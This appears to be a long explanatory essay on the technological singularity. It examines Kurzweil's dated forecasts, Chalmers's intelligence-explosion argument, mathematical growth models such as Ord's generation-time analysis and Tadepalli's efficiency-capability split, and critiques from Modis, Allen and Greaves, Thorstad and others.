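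The forecast date depends more on the speed of growth than on the brain estimate. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 bought 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000, which was 23 doublings short of the brain estimate. His curve covers those doublings in 24 years. They would take 31 years at a steady 16 months per doubling and 46 years at a steady two years, so at the slower rate $1,000 of computing would not match the brain until 2046, even if the brain estimate is exactly right.

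### From hardware to 2029 and 2045

Neither of Kurzweil's famous dates is a crossing point on this graph. He says that hardware as powerful as a brain is necessary but not sufficient, and that software matters even more.

Kurzweil bases his 2029 date on several forecasts. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and machines the size of a personal computer to have it by 2020. He expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and computers that could pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. The date could still hold even if he had underestimated the computing power of the brain a thousandfold. If computing power doubled every year, that error would delay the supercomputers from 2010 to 2020, nine years before 2029. The date depends much more on the software forecast than on the brain estimate.

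Kurzweil preferred to get the software by copying the brain. Researchers would first scan frozen brains slice by slice, and later send robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of living ones. They would turn the scans into working models of each brain region. In 2005 he counted models of a couple of dozen regions out of several hundred and expected a detailed understanding of all of them within two decades. The 2001 essay also mentions a different route, in which computers learn to read during the 2010s and then work through all the world's books and journals. Developers of large language models have followed a route much closer to this one, so human-level AI in 2029 would confirm Kurzweil's date but not the method he thought most promising.

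Kurzweil's argument for 2045, from his 2005 book, rests mostly on the amount of computing power the world could buy. He estimated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy about 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly the capacity of all human brains together. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing at that price, it would add a billion times that capacity each year. He thought this amounted to "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", so he dated the singularity to 2045.

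Nothing in the calculation makes a billion times a more significant threshold than a million. Had Kurzweil considered a million times enough, the 2001 curve would have put the singularity around 2038. If his estimate of the brain's computing power is 1,000 times too low, the date moves to about 2052 on that curve, or 2058 with doublings every 16 months. The 2045 date therefore combines his judgement of how much machine intelligence would count as a transformation with a forecast of when people could afford it.

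### People joined to machines

Kurzweil expects humans to merge with machines by 2045. In his 2005 account, billions of tiny robots in the brain's capillaries communicate with neurons, first to create virtual reality from within the nervous system and later to extend thought. The biological part of a person's intelligence stays about the same size, while the machine part at least doubles every year. At that rate, a machine part that started with a thousandth of the brain's capacity would match the brain after ten years and have a thousand times its capacity after twenty. Eventually, nearly all of the person's thinking would take place in the machine part.

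Kurzweil argues that the result is still human, because he defines humans as the species that seeks to go beyond its limits. He repeated the point in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), calling AI "a way of us expanding who we are". The philosopher Susan Schneider objects in the same article that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", so people who enhance themselves might unknowingly end their lives.

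Kurzweil had raised much the same difficulty himself, in one of the essays collected in 2020. If someone scans him and builds a perfect copy, he reasons, the copy is somebody else, since the original could be standing beside it. Replacing him bit by bit produces the same copy and leaves no original, so he should not survive that either. Yet his body already replaces its particles all the time, and he does not think that he keeps dying. He calls himself a pattern that persists while its material changes, but admits that this does not solve the puzzle. The question matters for the forecast because people alive today would benefit from a merger in 2045 only if they remained the same people afterward.

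Kurzweil's expectation of a merger also explains why he rejects Vinge's limit on prediction. When he wrote his first book in the 1980s, he found it hard to see past the arrival of superhuman machines, but by 2005 he held that people have "sufficient powers of abstraction to make meaningful statements" about life afterwards. He agrees that people without enhancements could not keep up with the change and would see a break in history. He thinks those who merge with the machines will be able to follow events and will see no such break.

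Enhanced people in 2050 may understand their world perfectly well, but Vinge's question was whether people can forecast it now, with ordinary brains. Kurzweil also makes the kind of claims about the later world that Vinge thought nobody could support. He expects the new intelligences to respect their biological heritage and to seem like "devoted servants" to people who stay as they are, using a trivial part of their attention. The curves for computing power give no information about motives. Kurzweil is confident because he assumes that the merger will produce minds descended from people, and that these minds will go on caring about people. Vinge feared that amplified humans could become a sinister elite. Kurzweil does allow that the singularity's "full story has not yet been written" and that it will increase people's power to act on destructive impulses.

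Vinge and Kurzweil both expect machines to improve their own designs. Vinge thinks the old rules stop applying at that point. Kurzweil uses the idea to answer the objection that progress cannot keep accelerating once it becomes too fast for human minds. He expects machines that think faster to take over the work, allowing the acceleration to continue.

### What changed in 2024 and 2026

Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the six epochs and both dates. According to expanding.mind's outline of the book, computing power per dollar doubles about every 16 months. In 2001, Kurzweil estimated the doubling time at one year and falling.

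Kurzweil has also changed his description of the trend. In 2001 he stressed that the data did not make a straight line on a logarithmic graph. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday he called the trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" that had held for 81 years. A straight line means ordinary exponential growth, without the second level of growth. The newer chart starts around 1940, so it leaves out some of the slow early decades that helped to bend the old one. That cannot explain why doublings now take longer than he reported in 2001. He has kept the same forecast dates, although the growth he now describes is slower and lacks the second level.

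The predicted gain in intelligence has shrunk instead. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. In a lecture reported in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he said that intelligence would "expand a millionfold" by 2045, and the website for *The Singularity Is Nearer* gives the same figure. A thousandfold difference is ten doublings, or about 13 years at the new pace. The later version relies on nanobots that connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to additional computing in the cloud.

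The 2029 milestone, by contrast, has become more demanding. In 1999 and 2005 it was the Turing test, which Kurzweil told Science Friday machines would probably pass sooner. He now uses the date for AGI, described in a quotation in *Machines of Loving Grace* as an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do". That is a far harder standard than holding a convincing conversation. The change gives the forecast more content but makes it awkward to treat 2029 as a single prediction unchanged since 1999.

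Kurzweil still held to both dates in 2026. When asked about AGI on the Moonshots podcast, he said "I still predict 2029", as quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*. Elon Musk had predicted 2026, and Kurzweil replied that people would see many things resembling AGI that year but would not be convinced. In September 2026 the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported that he still predicted AGI in 2029 and a millionfold gain in intelligence by 2045.

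A third date that has slipped is the one for "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to life expectancy for every year that passes. Kurzweil, who turned 78 in 2026, watches for it because he wants to live to see the merger. Hopewell (2026) reports in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* that Kurzweil said in his 2024 book that the most diligent and best-informed people would reach it by around 2030, but has said 2032 in interviews this year. He expects AI to speed up medicine by using simulations to find out in hours what clinical trials take years to show. Hopewell notes that even sympathetic researchers give later dates. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for longer lives, puts the odds at about even by the mid-to-late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050.

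## The intelligence explosion: machines that improve machines

Kurzweil relies on self-improving machines to keep an existing trend going. In Good's version, the machines are enough to cause an explosion even if no earlier trend continues. Later writers have tried to work out what must be true for the machines' improvements to add up to an explosion.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers gave the argument its most careful verbal form in 2010. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

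1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument does not depend on anyone's predicted dates. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to build intelligent systems. Nuclear war and a decision not to build the next machine are both defeaters, but a limit on possible intelligence is not, because it would mean the ability was missing. If anything that could prevent a singularity counted as a defeater, the argument would amount only to the claim that a singularity will come unless something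 prevents it.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Philosophers have objected that human thought does not follow a program, or that a program could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers can accept both points. If the brain works by some other physical process, engineers could build machines that use that process, and a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them. The remaining objection is that something non-physical drives the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not consider the question settled.

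The second premise requires people to create AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get a more intelligent result. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Copying a brain has a similar drawback, since beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, which makes this premise easier to accept than it was in 2010.

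The third premise contains Good's recursion, which depends on an assumption Chalmers calls the **proportionality thesis**, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th improvement takes intelligence past 100 times its starting level. But if a 10% gain makes possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began.

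Chalmers thinks diminishing returns of this kind may be the most serious obstacle within the argument itself. He replies that small differences in design ability can have large effects, and compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. That comparison is weak evidence for a rule meant to cover dozens of machine generations, and the philosopher David Thorstad has since argued against the thesis directly. Chalmers's better reply is that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, over as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

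He also removes the assumption that intelligence is a single measurable thing. The argument needs only some ability, G, such that systems with more of it can build systems with more still. Programming is a plausible candidate. The argument also needs another ability, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough, so that if G explodes, H does too.

This version shows where an explosion could fail. An increase in G might not lead to further increases, because intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, because people cannot build anything cleverer than themselves, or because returns diminish. G might also increase rapidly without improving many other abilities, so that machines became extraordinary programmers but stayed mediocre at science or at making peace. Or people and machines might be able to build more capable successors but not do so. Disasters and shortages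 of energy or money could prevent them, but Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation. People may decide against building such machines, and an AI+ may conclude that a more capable successor is not in its interests. Vinge had argued that competition makes such restraint hopeless, while Chalmers says only that it is not obvious that prevention could succeed indefinitely.

He concludes only that there is a prima facie case that several interesting abilities will explode unless something intervenes. His argument does not establish how fast this would happen, and estimating that requires equations.

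### The first equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled the computer science community after it begins to use machines as researchers. In the model, c is the size of the community, including both humans and machines, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending on machine researchers. Both c and x start at 1.

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = ac$$

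The constant a makes the human community on its own double x every four years. Combining the equations gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{a(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

The c² term makes growth hyperbolic, with an exponent p that is effectively 2 once c is large. If each year's budget would buy a tenth of the original community at starting prices, c reaches infinity after about 11 years. With ten times that budget it takes less than five years, and with a tenth of it about 21. The four-year figure, which is the sum of ever shorter doubling times, comes from a later simplification that leaves out the spending.

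In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, and found that growth reaches infinity at a finite date. He then tried weaker assumptions. The infinity disappeared when computing power was only proportional to knowledge, which Kurzweil also assumed in 2001. To Moravec's surprise, it returned when power rose with the square of knowledge. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he found that any exponent above 1 is enough. An exponent closer to 1 delays the infinity but does not remove it.

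### The current model

Most recent models start from an equation for the growth of ideas that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

- **A** is the level of technology. In models of AI research it usually means the efficiency of the software, or how much research work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power.
- **L** is the amount of research labour.
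- **δ** (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- **λ** (lambda) is at most 1 and measures how well the work divides among people doing it at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they are only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way.
- **β** (beta) is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth once A has quadrupled.

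If L stays fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones explained continued growth by arguing that better technology supports a larger population, which supplies more researchers, a process that takes human generations.

AI could provide a much faster loop. Suppose AI systems do research as well as people and supply all the labour. If C is the computing power available for running them, then

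$$L = CA$$

because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With C fixed, $\delta C^{\lambda}$ is just a constant, k. This is the familiar equation $dA/dt = kA^p$ with

$$p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Growth is therefore hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β, because each improvement in the software then adds more than enough new researchers to offset the next improvement being harder to find. A one-off increase in computing power raises k, which makes everything happen sooner, but it does not change p, so it cannot make growth hyperbolic if it wasn't already.

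Ord writes r for the exponent called p here, while other papers use r for the returns ratio, λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because they pass 1 at the same point, but elsewhere they differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the returns ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3. If the first doubling takes two years, growth with an exponent of 1.3 reaches infinity after almost 11 years. A reader who mistook the 2 for the exponent would expect that after four years.

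The ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, if historical data show that algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them have grown, that suggests the loop would explode once AI does the research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, split the exponent into two feedback loops. Existing ideas affect the search for new ones, which contributes 1 − β, and better AI does more of the searching, which contributes λ. They calculate the strength of a loop with several steps by multiplying the strengths of those steps, so one weak step weakens the whole loop. They point out that full automation of AI research does not guarantee an explosion, although Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. If β exceeds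 λ, growth will slow down even if machines do all the research.

The simple model also omits some feedback loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds research in other sectors and the extra research that higher economic output pays for. Better chips, for example, can sustain growth when new software ideas become too hard to find for software research to sustain it alone. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Other additions to the model make an explosion less likely. AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that if thinking and experiments are strong enough complements, the loop dies out however many researchers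 there are.

### What the exponent does, and where the equation fails

The difference between values of p is easiest to see with A = 1 at the start and k = 1 a year.

| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | – |

All three processes begin growing at the same rate. After ten years, the first has grown 36-fold and the second about 22,000-fold. The third reaches infinity after two years.

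Modellers do not take that last entry literally. Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this usually show that the equations stop being valid before the infinite point, and he settled for predicting growth by a factor of at least 100 before then. The end of the p = 1.5 column shows why. A reaches 10,000 at year 1.98 and a million at year 1.998, so the last hundredfold improvement takes less than a week. A is supposed to rise because AI systems design better software, test it and often train a new model with it, but the equation leaves out the time this work takes and lets each improvement contribute to the next immediately.

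If the real ceiling is a million times the starting level, the equation could be roughly right over several orders of magnitude and wrong only for the last few days. How much of the curve is accurate depends on what the equation leaves out, which Ord examines in his 2026 paper.

### Growth without a singularity

Ord's first result concerns the equation's form. In $dA/dt = kA^p$, growth that eventually outpaces every exponential always reaches infinity on a finite date. But there is no particular reason why the rate of progress must be a power of A. For a general rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the date of the singularity:

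$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

For $A^{1.5}$, starting from 1, this comes to 2, as in the table. For A log A it is infinite, so there is no singularity, but growth is still doubly exponential. Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. Such growth could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Ord later discovered that Kurzweil had preferred the same formula in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world.

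As Ord says, this result is close to a curiosity on its own. A log A lies in a very narrow gap between exponential and hyperbolic growth, and slight duplication of effort would push the process out of that gap. The gap becomes much wider when he drops the assumption that feedback is continuous.

### Generation time

When an AI system helps design its successor, research improves only once the successor is ready, so progress comes in steps. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, by analogy with epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

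If p = 2, A gains A² at each step. With yearly steps and a starting value of 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. Under the continuous equation with the same rule, A reaches infinity at the end of year one. With yearly steps it never does, because any finite period contains only finitely many steps and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the steps get shorter but never shorter than some fixed minimum, such as a minute.

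A true singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough that infinitely many steps fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. If $T_n$ is the length of step n and $\Delta A_n$ the improvement it brings, his theorem is that A reaches infinity on a finite date exactly when

$$\sum T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

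A singularity requires both conditions, however easily one of them is met. If the steps last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total duration grows slowly but without limit, so there is no singularity even if each step multiplies A by $2^A$. If step n instead lasts $1/n^{1.01}$ years, which is only slightly shorter, infinitely many steps finish in about a century. A then reaches infinity even if the steps add only 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

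So the speed of the loop matters far more than the size of each improvement. Doubling time, which people quote more often, can't replace generation time as a measure of that speed. If each step multiplies A by more than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero while every step still takes six months.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come anywhere near zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but the gains probably run out early if the underlying model stays the same. Better pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

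In a numerical example, each generation improves A by 10%, the first takes 26 weeks, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum generation time, infinitely many generations would fit into five years. If no generation can take less than a week, the shortening stops after about 4.8 years, when A has grown 19-fold. From then on A grows exponentially, but about 142-fold a year, compared with 21% a year at the beginning.

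Ord finds roughly this course plausible. Growth first proceeds at the speed of human research, then the growth rate climbs, and then growth becomes exponential and very fast, at machine speed. Eventually A approaches some ceiling and levels off. Only the second phase, in which the growth rate climbs, looks like the approach to a singularity.

### More labour or more intelligence

The substitution L = CA lets modellers avoid defining intelligence, but as Ord notes, the model then describes an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion, which produces ever more researchers of the same ability. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so if that helped more.

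It is a lower bound only if the machines can already do every part of the research. The equation assumes that enough weak researchers can match one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates progress in efficiency, which is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do.

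With a fixed number of people and chips, an explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, work piles up at the tasks that still need people. With Tadepalli's estimate of how far one task can stand in for another, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks raises total research output only about sixfold, and on 90% of them about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks and becomes too thin on each. In symbols, the conditions are

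$$\lambda\eta > \beta \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta$$

When technology improves by 1%, η is the percentage gain in efficiency and μ is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do. σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task substitutes for another. When η = 1, the first condition is the same as λ > β in the simpler model. The second condition is new and is the part of the mathematics closest to Good's original claim that the machines become better designers, but it counts only the tasks that machines can do and leaves out how far they might surpass people at them.

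A model of intelligence itself would need a scale for measuring it. Chess programs have improved steadily in Elo, the usual rating system, but Elo is logarithmic, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether growth is faster than exponential can therefore depend on the choice of scale. A singularity depends less on this choice, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

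Some measures can become infinite, though, without an AI system's abilities becoming unlimited. The evaluation organisation METR reports a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On Ord's analysis, an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The system might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, meaning that it results from how something is measured and disappears with a better measure.

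### Ceilings and what data can show

An explosion could also stop long before it reached the greatest possible intelligence. The best neural network may perform well below the best possible algorithm, and the best silicon chip well below what physics allows. Training data may lack knowledge that people never write down. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and would fail to predict chaotic systems. Different explosions might therefore end at different levels, and Ord warns against assuming that the result would be all-knowing or perfectly rational.

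Ord's results also limit what anyone could learn by watching an explosion begin. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, and the pattern continued, A would grow as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with t in months. That is about 1,300-fold in a year but finite on every date, though many readers of the economic models would conclude from the first three figures that the curve was hyperbolic. Whether a singularity lies ahead depends on the relationship between A and its growth rate over the whole future, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it. An exponent above 1 is only limited evidence for an explosion. Near the threshold, tiny differences decide the outcome, and measurements of AI ability are rough. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, which are easier to define than intelligence.

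He does not find the absence of a singularity reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, and safety research and public institutions would have a tenth of the time to respond.

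## The case against a singularity

Ord doubts that growth can become infinite, but he takes an intelligence explosion seriously. Some other critics deny that machines could start one, and some expect growth to slow before it becomes explosive. Others accept that a singularity may come and dispute only the date.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) instead sort the sceptics by their attitude to forecasting. "Weak" sceptics are willing to predict technology decades ahead but think that believers use the wrong model. "Strong" sceptics think such predictions are impossible or not worth making. A weak sceptic can still reject the singularity outright, as does the main example, the physicist Theodore Modis, who holds that it cannot happen.

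### Modis and the S-curve

Modis first criticized Kurzweil's 2005 book in a review, *The Singularity Myth* (2006), and gave the full argument in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He starts from a law of natural growth that produces an S-curve, in which the speed of growth depends on both how much has happened and how much remains before the ceiling. When the S-curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction f/(1 − f) of the S-curve's value. The gap is 11% when f is a tenth and 100% when f is a half.

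Modis then argues that a process that has completed less than about a tenth of its growth cannot yet have a serious effect on society. Computers have already had one, so on this rule they have at most about a tenfold improvement left. Modis supports the rule with American oil production, world population and Moore's law, and places the start of serious effects between 7% and 13% of the ceiling in each case.

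The rule failed for Moore's law. In 2012 Modis expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow at most eightfold. Intel's Poulson chip, his data point for that year, had 3.1 billion, which puts the ceiling at about 25 billion. By 2022 the largest processor had 114 billion. It joined two pieces of silicon, but each had 57 billion.

Modis's population figures show how such estimates go wrong. When he fits an S-curve to the twentieth century alone, population is already levelling off, but fitting one to the past 2,000 years gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in the year 2700, with an error of up to 75% either way. He also predicted in 2005 that the share of Americans online would settle at about 72%, but Fisher and Severini put it at around 92% and still rising. They add that an S-curve suits a percentage, which has a natural maximum, but that applying one to the whole history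 of technology assumes what the model should explain.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and expects a new one to take over. Modis agrees, but in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) he puts slow periods between the curves. In 2012 he added that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. The small curves last longest in the middle of the large one, so he uses their lengths to estimate how much growth remains. Windows XP lasted longer than any of Microsoft's other operating systems, and its successors lasted little more than half as long, so he judged the whole line to be between 69% and 80% exhausted. He expected a lull of about 20 years in both operating systems and chips, with new curves starting around 2030.

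Chips had no such lull. If each piece of silicon is treated as a separate chip, the highest transistor count doubled about every 2.4 years between 2012 and 2022. But progress was slower than Kurzweil had forecast. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, his own data show that the computing power available for a fixed sum fell short of his prediction by a factor of 100. Kurzweil rightly says that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves take to level off, which neither has a reliable way to determine.

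### The milestones

Kurzweil used historical milestones that Modis had collected, so Modis does not accuse him of choosing them to fit his curve. Modis had taken 302 milestones from fifteen timelines and grouped them into 28. He acknowledges that only twelve of the timelines were independent. He supplied the dates for one of the others, and another consisted of his own guesses. One of the fifteen came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Modis also suggests that the acceleration may be an illusion, because people remember recent events better than distant ones.

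Modis fitted an S-curve and an exponential to the milestones. The S-curve puts the next two in 2033 and 2078. The exponential puts the next five in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change following within about two years. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that the exponential's first three milestones never appeared and takes this as confirmation that there will be no singularity.

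The result is evidence against the milestone chart but has little bearing on Kurzweil's date of 2045, which rests on the growth of computing. The curve Modis calls exponential is exponential in the number of milestones. Measured in years, it is a hyperbola, like Kurzweil's version of the chart, and reaches infinity in the early 2020s. Modis also chooses the milestones himself, and he accepts that advances in AI could be part of the one expected in 2033. Small changes in method also move the date. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* fits a hyperbola to the same series and gets 2029, which it interprets as the point after which change slows down.

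Modis has a better objection to Kurzweil's "knee", the point where an exponential seems to turn sharply upwards. An exponential has no such point, because the apparent knee moves whenever the graph's scale changes. Kevin Kelly made a similar complaint in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not a point of infinity. This is close to Vinge's meaning, but it does not show where on the curve the horizon lies.

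### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves suppose that a singularity "might one day occur" but expect it to take a very long time. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argue that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding unlikely by 2045 unless neuroscience sped up enormously.

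Allen and Greaves expected the opposite because of what they called the "complexity brake". The more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so that understanding it "is getting harder as we learn more", in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). Better scans would not solve the problem, because a programmer also has to know how the parts work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats the example of a bird, whose flight cannot be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone. Allen and Greaves made an exception for rare, unpredictable insights.

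In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that his critics had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. He replied that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, since it has to fit into the genome. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, or about 50 million after compression, and he assigned half of the compressed total to the brain. Twenty-five million bytes cannot specify 100 trillion connections one by one, so he concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of designs and learn the rest. Kurzweil also argued that software improves as well as hardware. On one production-planning problem, computers became 43 million times faster in 15 years, with a factor of about 1,000 due to faster processors and about 43,000 due to better algorithms.

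The genome argument puts a limit on how much information the brain's design contains, but it gives little indication of how soon people can work the design out, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to analyse.

Progress in AI since 2011 has undermined Allen and Greaves's argument in a different way. Cannon (2011) pointed out in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can model systems they do not understand. Cannon was thinking of brain scans, but much the same is true of machine learning. Developers choose a network and a training goal, and training then sets billions of numbers whose meaning nobody has to know. The resulting systems write software and prove theorems, without the massive acceleration in neuroscience that Allen and Greaves thought essential. Their third route, building an equivalent from scratch, turned out to be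 much easier than they expected.

The complexity brake may still apply to understanding. Developers find it hard to explain how their own models work, but they have kept building better ones. Kurzweil, too, had expected most of the software to come from studying brains.

### Do ideas become too hard to find?

Thorstad objects to the proportionality thesis, the assumption about growth that Good's and Chalmers's arguments both need. He regards it as an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect the opposite. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Research needs many inputs, and the slowest can hold up the rest. Energy, money and the size of atoms all set limits. And performance tends to rise more slowly than the computing power behind it.

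His main evidence on ideas comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort that often to maintain the same growth rate.

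An explosion is possible even when research productivity is falling, provided the returns ratio, λ/β, is above 1. The 18-fold increase in effort is just over four doublings, and chip density doubled about 21 times in the same period of a little over 40 years, which gives a ratio of about 5. One of the best-known examples of ideas getting harder to find would therefore support an explosion if machines could do all the work, including running the factories and experiments. For the economy as a whole, the same paper's estimates imply a ratio of only about a third, and the loop would die out.

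The answer therefore depends on the figure for AI research, which cannot be inferred from the figures for chips or the whole economy. It matters a great deal which side of the threshold that figure falls on. Sandberg (2009) concludes in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

The number of researchers could also rise much faster than it did in the past. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion* says that cognitive labour by AI has grown hundreds of times faster than human cognitive labour. Growth at that speed could more than offset a doubling in the difficulty of the problem every 13 years, even with a ratio below 1. Progress would be very fast as long as the supply of computing power kept growing, but it would not sustain itself.

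Thorstad's evidence on performance comes from Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found in 2022 that exponential gains in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold, but nobody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. A partial reply is that whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them, as with chess ratings. Thorstad's objection is stronger for weather, because forecasters care about extra days of accurate prediction, and each one takes much more computing than the last.

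The technologist Ramez Naam has suggested that the difficulty of building a mind may rise with the square of its intelligence. Suppose a team with an ability of 1 builds a machine with an ability of 2. In the same amount of time, that machine can then build one of about 2.8, which builds one of about 3.4, then 3.7, and no machine reaches 4. Nobody knows whether difficulty does rise this way. Smith (2026) recounts in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that Naam was still arguing in September 2026 that no intelligence explosion was imminent.

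The time experiments take may limit progress more than the supply of ideas does. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers who make discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent researchers choose better hypotheses, but each test takes just as long. Even a researcher who chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when each test was 100 times faster. The simulation leaves out the possibility that a clever researcher might invent a quicker test, and Luuk accepts that purely digital work largely escapes the limit. The argument is therefore stronger against a sudden transformation of medicine or manufacturing than against rapid improvement in AI software.

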